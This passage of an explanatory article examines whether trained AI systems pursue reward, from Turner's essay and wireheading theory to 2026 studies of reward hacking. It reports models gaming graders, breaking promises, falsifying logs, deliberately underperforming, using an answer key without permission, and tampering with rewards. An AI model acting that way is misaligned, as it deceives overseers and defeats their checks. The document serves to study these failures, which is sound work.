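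Turner's claim about goodness is harder to assess. He thinks rewards are a schedule for reinforcing some ways of behaving over others, and that it is a mistake to read them as a ranking of states and actions. The corridor robot's shaped rewards support him, because they gave it nothing for reaching the door, which was what its owner wanted. But by the Markov reward theorem, some reward functions represent preferences. The same numbers can express the owner's preferences and serve as weights in the robot's training, so Turner is right about the role of reward in an update but not about every use of a reward function. Philosophers face a similar question about people. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) asks what in a human being, if anything, corresponds to a reward function, given that it would have to supply the signals for learning.

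The claim about what agents will value is a prediction. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward. He imagines a person who trains a robot to put trash in a bin by pressing a button whenever it succeeds. Each press strengthens whatever led to the success, which is probably the robot's ability to recognise trash and pick it up. Later, the robot works out that the button causes these updates, so it could press the button itself. Turner sees no reason why it would, because thoughts about the button have not led to reward and so training has not strengthened them. A robot that cares about putting trash away could also foresee that pressing the button would make it care about pressing buttons instead, so less trash would reach the bin.

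Turner holds this view with some reservations. He expects agents to value reward to some extent, as many people do, and he isn't certain that a network's updates can be described in everyday terms such as "thoughts about trash". In 2023 he added a note saying the essay is about policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment.

### Does training select for reward-seeking?

In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that training searches for policies with high returns. If a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task, so training should come to favour the reward-seeking policy.

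Turner answers that selecting for reward also selects for everything that correlates with reward. If an agent earns a reward only by reaching the exit, and the exit is the only red object, training selects equally for reaching exits and reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that try to maximise it.

This answer works only if completing the task and earning the reward always coincide. Lukas Finnveden pointed out in the comments that they rarely do when people supply the rewards. Suppose a human rater misjudges 5 answers in every 100. An agent that always gives the correct answer earns 95 rewards, while an agent that predicts the rater's judgement perfectly can earn 100. The average update then favours predicting the rater, if the agent ever tries it.

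Steve Byrnes, another commenter, argued that the first few rewards an agent receives may fit either goal, getting the reward or getting the task done, so the agent could come to want the task done before it has any interest in the reward. If it then understands its own training, it may avoid the actions that would teach it to want something else. Training also often includes a penalty on complexity, which can favour a policy with a slightly lower return. Much therefore depends on whether the agent has a concept of reward before its other goals are settled. Language models are trained on text about reinforcement learning before their own reinforcement learning begins. Turner said he had not analysed this case, and he later revised his view on it.

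Engineers also select among training methods, by comparing how much reward the resulting agents earn and dropping the methods that do badly. If they had tested the coin agent on levels with the coin in random places, they would have changed the method or the training levels. This selection favours agents that aim at the reward, but only if the tests separate the reward from the things that usually accompany it.

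An agent can also pursue reward as a means to another goal. If it knows that a low score will lead to updates that change what it wants, it has a reason to score well for as long as training lasts. By Turner's definition it is not a reward optimiser, although it may behave exactly like one during training.

Some of the disagreement is about novelty and wording. Chris van Merwijk, one of Hubinger's co-authors, commented that their 2019 paper already contained Turner's basic point. Turner replied that the paper obscures this point by repeatedly calling the reward an objective.

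### Agents that learn to follow their rewards

Even a policy-gradient method can produce an agent that tracks its reward, according to a reply in the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target*. The reply's example is a choice between a left lever, which gives a reward of 1, and a right lever, which gives 0. A network with no input learns to pull the left lever. If an experimenter stops the training and swaps the rewards, the network keeps pulling the left lever.

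Now suppose the network has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, and that the levers' rewards sometimes swap during training. It can learn to pull one lever until that lever has failed perhaps five times in a row, then switch to the other. It will keep doing this after training ends and the network is no longer updated. The training method is the same, but this agent's choices depend on its rewards.

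The sphere agent also observed its rewards but didn't use them, apparently because it didn't need to in training. An expert was always present, so copying the expert was enough. A network facing levers that swap, however, can do well only by using its rewards.

It is less clear whether the lever network values reward. As the reply notes, a one-line rule that repeats the last choice unless it has stopped giving reward would behave in much the same way. Turner's test doesn't apply, because in this game earning the reward and completing the task are the same thing. One could separate them by showing the network a false reward of 1 when it pulls the lever that gives none. It would presumably keep pulling that lever, so it follows the number in its input, regardless of where that number comes from.

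### When reward is the objective by construction

Some programs maximise reward because their designers wrote the maximisation into them. Value iteration is a simple case. The program keeps a table with a value V(s) for each state and repeatedly applies the rule

V(s) ← max over a of [R(s, a) + γ × expected V(next state)].

In the corridor, reaching the door earns 1, γ is 0.9, and all the values start at 0. After one round the value of s₁ is 1, and after two rounds the value of s₀ is 0.9. The robot then takes whichever action leads to the highest total. If the owner changes the rewards and runs the program again, the robot's behaviour changes before it has received any new reward.

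Turner accepts that reward is the target of value iteration. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, a person using value iteration would travel there to take it. He argues, however, that learning algorithms are guaranteed to find such a policy only if the agent tries everything, which no real agent could survive. This is a good argument for agents that learn only from experience, but an agent that plans with a model of the world can evaluate an action without having tried it.

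The same online discussion gives two examples from practice. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, looks ahead through possible moves, scores each by its estimated chance of winning plus a bonus for exploring, and favours those with the highest scores. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses and a program returns the one that a reward model scores highest. The whole system maximises the reward model's score, whatever goal the language model itself has learned.

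The purest case of an agent whose goal is reward is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It considers every program that could be generating its observations and rewards, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer could run it exactly. Turner agrees that AIXI would take control of its own reward signal, but he knows of no trained system that becomes more like AIXI as it becomes more capable.

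### Maximising a signal or a state of the world

A decade before Turner's essay, writers on advanced AI commonly assumed that all reinforcement learning agents were like AIXI. Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) says that in the real world, reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* likewise calls this the "only goal" of the reinforcement learning agents of its time. The coin agent is a counterexample among trained policies, but the claim is true of agents that choose their actions by predicting the reward signal.

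Such an agent has a reason to take control of its reward signal, which researchers call wireheading. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, describes wireheading as almost by definition the most rational course for a reward-maximising agent. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau argued in 2011 that a sufficiently capable agent would choose to use a "delusion box", a device for altering its own observations.

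Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes the inner reward ř, which depends on what the agent has actually achieved, from the observed reward r, which is the only one the agent sees. The two are related by r = d(ř), where the function d depends on the state of the world. If nobody has tampered with the sensors, d leaves ř unchanged, but if the agent has set its sensor to report 1 whatever happens, d(ř) is always 1.

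Suppose the delivery robot has an 80% chance of getting a parcel to the customer, and its inner reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. It could instead rig the sensor at the door and leave the parcel at the depot.

| Plan | Expected observed reward | Expected utility, if only delivery counts |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the parcel | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rig the sensor | 1 | 0 |

A robot that maximises the observed reward rigs the sensor. If it instead maximises a utility function over states of the world, it delivers the parcel, because it can predict that rigging the sensor would produce a reading of 1 but leave the parcel at the depot.

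Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes building agents of the latter kind even when they have to learn how the world works. The agent infers a model of its environment from experience, uses the model to estimate the hidden state of the world, and applies its utility function to that estimate. The utility has to depend on the agent's past actions as well as its observations. If the robot hangs a photograph of a delivered parcel in front of its camera, its observations may be the same as after a real delivery. The robot needs its record of hanging the photograph to know that the image isn't evidence of a delivery. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard compares this with his concern for his dogs. He wants them to be well, so he avoids delusions that would prevent him from knowing how they are.

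Under this proposal, the designer has to identify "the parcel" in a model that the agent has built for itself, which requires assumptions about the environment. She also has to know what to put in the utility function. Dewey addresses this second problem with an agent that is uncertain about its utility function and learns about it over time. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, the agent evaluates each possible future by the utility functions that would seem likely if that future came about. This gives the robot an incentive to get its owner to say that late parcels are fine, if it can, because it would then have evidence for a utility function that is easier to satisfy. Everitt and Hutter use rewards as evidence about the true utility function, and they are concerned with agents that subvert either the evidence or the rewards.

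A utility maximiser applies the function it has now to the states it predicts, while the other design predicts the number that some device will deliver later. Whether the numbers are rewards or utilities doesn't separate the two designs, since any utility function over histories can be turned into a reward for each step. The value-iteration robot in the corridor counts as a utility maximiser because it applies its own table, which gives a reward for going through the door and none for rigging a sensor.

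Both designs also require a place in the program where the designer can write what the agent should maximise, and a network trained by a policy-gradient method has no such place. An owner who rewards the robot only for parcels that really arrive removes one source of error, but the rewards still only weight the updates, and the robot could learn to head for red doors.

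## Do trained language models pursue reward?

Developers train language models with reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, where an automatic grader scores each attempt. The models often learn to score well without doing what the developers wanted. People call this "reward hacking", but the term covers three kinds of behaviour, and not all of them involve pursuing reward.

Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts lists, and the grader runs ten tests on the program.

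- The model may write a program that stores the ten correct answers and sorts nothing. This is an unintended solution, also known as specification gaming. The model need not know that a grader exists, if similar programs earned rewards earlier in training.
- The model may store the answers because it believes that the grader runs only these ten tests. This is reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards.
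- The model may value a high score for its own sake. It would then rather overwrite the score and write no program than write a working program and get no score.

All three could produce the same ten stored answers, so a researcher can't tell them apart from the program alone. Changing the model's beliefs can help distinguish them. If the model comes to believe that the grader rewards readable code, a reward-seeking model should start writing readable code, while a model that stores answers out of habit should keep storing them. To find out whether a model values the score for its own sake, a researcher has to separate the score from the task and from anything else a high score might bring, such as avoiding further training.

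A model's written reasoning is limited evidence of whether it pursues reward. Alex Turner, who denied in a 2022 essay that reward is the trained agent's goal, points out that a model could write "to get higher reward, I should do X" for several reasons. It may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or imitating texts about AI systems. Or it may be pursuing reward, either as a means to something else or as an end.

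### Implanting opposite beliefs

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about the grader and measured how their behaviour changed. The study was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

A capable model may suspect a test if the prompt states the grader's preference. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, treated a conflict between the grader and the user as a test and wrote the code that the user preferred. Instead of using the prompt, the researchers trained models further on about 4,600 invented documents for each belief about what the grader rewards. These articles, memos and textbook pages presented the belief as fact but never showed a model acting on it, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

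Implanting a single belief in a model gives ambiguous results. Suppose a model learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, and starts using them instead of loops. It may be pursuing the grader's approval, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. In an early trial, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, so it used comprehensions.

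The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite pairs of beliefs. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers some feature f and another party, such as users, prefers its opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. Højmark and colleagues define the grader gap as

rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the other party prefers f.

A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and a model that follows the other party has a negative gap.

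To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, because the original model already favoured the grader and the training did shift it towards users. Their explanation is plausible, but it means that changes in the gap are more reliable than its absolute size.

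### The broken promise

The main results come from o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers used checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, from a stage meant only to improve its capabilities.

In one test, the model needs administrator rights to finish a coding task. To get them, it must promise a supervisor never to use an editing tool that the task requires. One copy of the model has documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents say the reverse.

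| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The log-odds of a rate p are log(p/(1 − p)). The researchers use this scale for most of their comparisons because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

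The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it learned anything new about the grader, so the belief that the grader rewards completion didn't make it dishonest. The opposite belief made it mostly honest, although the same documents said the leadership wanted the task finished at all costs. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model faced a penalty unless it falsified a report to a regulator.

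In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs tests, which would fail without the editing tool, and made the promise while planning to break it. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so it is weaker evidence than the rates.

The gap between the grader's influence and the leadership's could grow because the grader's rises or because the leadership's falls. A larger experiment on coding style helps to distinguish these explanations. At each of four checkpoints, the researchers trained 36 copies of the model, covering three style choices and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gaps between the grader and the other parties grew during training, while the gaps among the other parties changed much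 less. If the leadership had simply lost influence, its gaps with users and EU law should have changed too. The grader's gaps grew clearly on short Python tasks and the promise task, but the results were mixed on ethical dilemmas and longer programming exercises.

### From cheating on tests to pleasing graders

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained two models on coding tasks in a way that led them to cheat by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues compared each model with its original version on the choice between comprehensions and loops. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The smaller rise fits Redwood's impression that Kimi K2.5 had learned the cheating less thoroughly.

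The documents never mentioned editing test files, and choosing a loop over a comprehension isn't cheating. The training that rewarded an unintended solution also increased reward-seeking here, although a model could in principle learn one trick without caring what graders want.

These results may not apply to models in use. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training and all came from one training run, and most of the tasks were short. Training a model on false documents may also change more than the intended belief, and the researchers didn't compare the models broadly before and after. Most of the reported rates come from one round of this training, although five repetitions on a smaller model gave rates within about six points of each other.

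The definition of reward-seeking is also broad. It covers both a model that pursues the grader's approval for its own sake and one that pursues it only to avoid being modified. The experiments therefore show that beliefs about the grader influenced the models' choices, but not why the models acted on those beliefs.

### Reasoning about graders

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog by Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, examines what models write about graders in their reasoning. It defines "metagaming" as reasoning about feedback or oversight that is outside the task's scenario, for example about whether hidden tests will run after the model submits its work.

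Metagaming increased during the same stage of o3's training, on both capability and alignment tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in one test the reasoning stayed about the same length while metagaming rose steadily. The model also began to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it, which made metagaming harder to find.

Safety training had uneven effects. The following rates compare the late checkpoint with the o3 that OpenAI released:

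| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Deliberately underperforming | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the improvement in the first row came from the model learning to be honest for the right reasons or learning not to write down its thoughts about oversight.

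In ordinary use, they confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. These figures count only reasoning that the model wrote down. The two rates aren't comparable because they come from different models. Metagaming isn't the same as reward-seeking, since a model can reason about what a grader will reward and then ignore it.

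*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler test that sets the user's request against a reward. The prompt asks for an odd or an even number, but a stray field attaches a reward to the opposite kind. The late checkpoint followed the reward more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3. It did not follow a field named "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't just obeying any hint in the prompt. It sometimes followed the reward even when the prompt warned that a person would review its reasoning if it disobeyed the user, and in some of those cases it had concluded that the warning was a bluff.

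### What the 2026 system cards report

A system card is a developer's report on the testing of a new model. Several from 2026 describe models that keep track of their graders. Højmark and colleagues summarise three from Anthropic:

- Early training snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers to suit. A monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.
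- Claude Mythos Preview gained access to an answer key without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.
- Claude Fable 5 represented environments that were easy to exploit differently from those that were not. When researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training.

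The Fable 5 result is the most informative because the researchers intervened on the representation instead of only detecting it. It suggests that information about the grader helped the model earn reward. Digital Applied (2026), a secondary account of the Fable 5 card, reports hidden awareness of grading in about 24% of training episodes and active exploitation in 6%, both in coding environments with a high risk of exploitation. These rates come from environments where the problem was most likely, so they don't describe the model's general behaviour.

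METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The cheating clearly targeted the evaluation, but it doesn't show whether the model pursued a high score for its own sake.

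Reports from deployment give lower rates, but for a different kind of behaviour. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that its monitoring found concerning actions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, and that these actions aimed at finishing the user's task rather than at any independent goal. As Højmark and colleagues say of the Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 findings, awareness of a grader is not a direct measure of reward-seeking.

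### What Turner retracts and what he maintains

As reward hacking became common, people began asking Turner whether it had refuted his 2022 essay. In a later essay, he retracts one of his arguments. He had reasoned that reward-seeking could become a system's main goal only if it appeared early in training, when the system would not yet have learned about reward. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so rewards can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

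He now considers it more likely than he did in 2022 that a model will come to value reward for its own sake. Besides knowing what reward is, a model may have learned the stereotype that clever AI systems seek it, and may act accordingly. He also thinks developers could easily produce such a model on purpose, perhaps just by instructing it to prioritise reward.

Turner still stands by all three claims of his 2022 essay, including the prediction that trained systems won't mainly pursue the reward signal. He argues that nearly all the reward hacking seen so far consists of unintended solutions, which the essay was not about. The contrastive experiments are evidence against that description of reward hacking, because the late o3 checkpoint changed its behaviour when only its beliefs about other parties' preferences changed. But the experiments don't show that the checkpoint valued the reward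 signal itself.

Turner's main experimental evidence is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which Anthropic tested whether specification gaming could develop into something worse. Anthropic took a Claude model through a series of tasks leading to one where it could change its own reward function. By Turner's count, it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is evidence against a strong drive to tamper with rewards in that model. It is weaker evidence about reward-seeking in general, because a model can also choose ordinary actions for the reward they bring, and Turner accepts that nobody has a reliable test for this motive.

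He has also said what would prove him wrong. A published result would have to show a system that:

- chooses more reward without completing the task over completing the task without more reward, in over 70% of cases and across varied tasks
- learned this from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations that favour reward
- tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering stored scores or deceiving whoever assigns them

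Turner predicts that no system will meet these conditions. He also predicts that, even if one does, nobody will show that reinforcement learning caused this independently of text about misbehaving AI in the model's training data.

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) nearly meet the conditions in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a large Claude model, which they call Hacker-Opus, on 80 of Anthropic's training environments that they knew allowed cheating. Hacker-Opus was willing to tamper with its own reward function. It also gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader, and in simulated security tests it attacked outside systems to steal an answer key. Before this training, the model never made such attacks. Hacker-Opus seemed well aligned when no grader was visible and misbehaving would not have earned a high reward.

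It is debatable whether this was standard training. Qi and colleagues chose environments that they knew were flawed, but they consider the result a plausible picture of a normal training run in which nobody works hard to prevent cheating. Willingness to tamper is also a weaker finding than a reliable preference for reward over the task. Still, the study suggests that a general tendency to pursue scores is much easier to produce than the 8 cases in 33,000 suggested. It also shows that the tendency is hard to detect, since Hacker-Opus did well on most ordinary alignment tests. In its assessment of recent security incidents involving its models, Anthropic concedes that audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

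### Other things a trained system might pursue

A model that tries to score well may not have reward as its goal even if it isn't interested in the task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward is one of several goals that training could favour for the same reasons. When an action earns reward, training strengthens whatever produced the action, and that then has more influence on how the deployed system behaves. A system could pursue any link in this chain. Redwood calls such systems fitness-seekers and describes three idealised types:

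- A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants a high reward for the current episode, which is the set of actions that share a reward.
- A return-on-the-action seeker wants a high return for its current action, counting only the rewards that come afterwards.
- A deployment influence seeker wants to be the system that developers choose to use, even if that means giving up reward now.

When the only reward comes at the end of an episode, as is usual for language models, the first two behave identically. They can differ when rewards arrive at several steps. Suppose that at step two a system can secretly add either 2 points to the reward for step one or 1 point to the reward for step two. A system that seeks the highest total reward adds the 2 points to step one. A return-on-the-action seeker adds the 1 point to step two, because rewards for earlier steps don't count towards its current return.

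Redwood thinks these goals are plausible because each is simple and applies in every training environment. By contrast, a schemer, which wants influence to achieve a long-term goal, has to keep working out that scoring well serves that goal. Training may gradually remove this extra reasoning if it never affects the score. This is a theoretical argument, and Redwood expects real systems to have mixed motives.

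The differences matter for safety. Redwood proposes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a system full control of its own training on an isolated computer. A reward-on-the-episode seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even if nobody will deploy it afterwards. An influence seeker should refuse and so avoid revealing itself. If developers keep removing the systems that fail such tests, they may end up with influence seekers or schemers that pass. The test also works only if the system believes the offer.

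Commenters on the odd-and-even test disagreed about whether it was an honest test of this kind. One argued that openly following the reward was such a bad strategy for a schemer or an influence seeker that the late checkpoint was probably close to a reward-on-the-episode seeker. Another replied that the checkpoint had not yet had any safety training. On this view, the test can't distinguish between these types, because the checkpoint had little reason to think that misbehaviour would have bad consequences for it. In its long and tangled reasoning, it often concluded that nobody would check, or that the developers secretly wanted it to follow the reward.

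### The claims in dispute

None of these results contradicts Turner's point about definitions, and the o3 experiment supports it. The early and late checkpoints came from the same training run, but only the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on the grader. If reward were a trained system's goal by definition, the two checkpoints would not differ in this way.

His prediction is in more doubt. Paul Christiano objected in 2022 that training would eventually favour systems that choose whatever they expect to be rewarded. The grader gap grew during o3's training, and Fable 5's reward fell when researchers suppressed its representation of the grader. Both results are what we would expect if Christiano was right. It no longer seems reasonable to assume that a language model will ignore its grader just because reward only weights the updates.

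It remains unknown whether any model values reward for its own sake. Researchers could also use implanted beliefs to investigate this. They could convince one copy of a model that its scores affect its later training and deployment, and another that nobody will use its scores for anything. If both copies sacrificed the task for a higher score, their behaviour would be much harder to explain as a means to some other goal.
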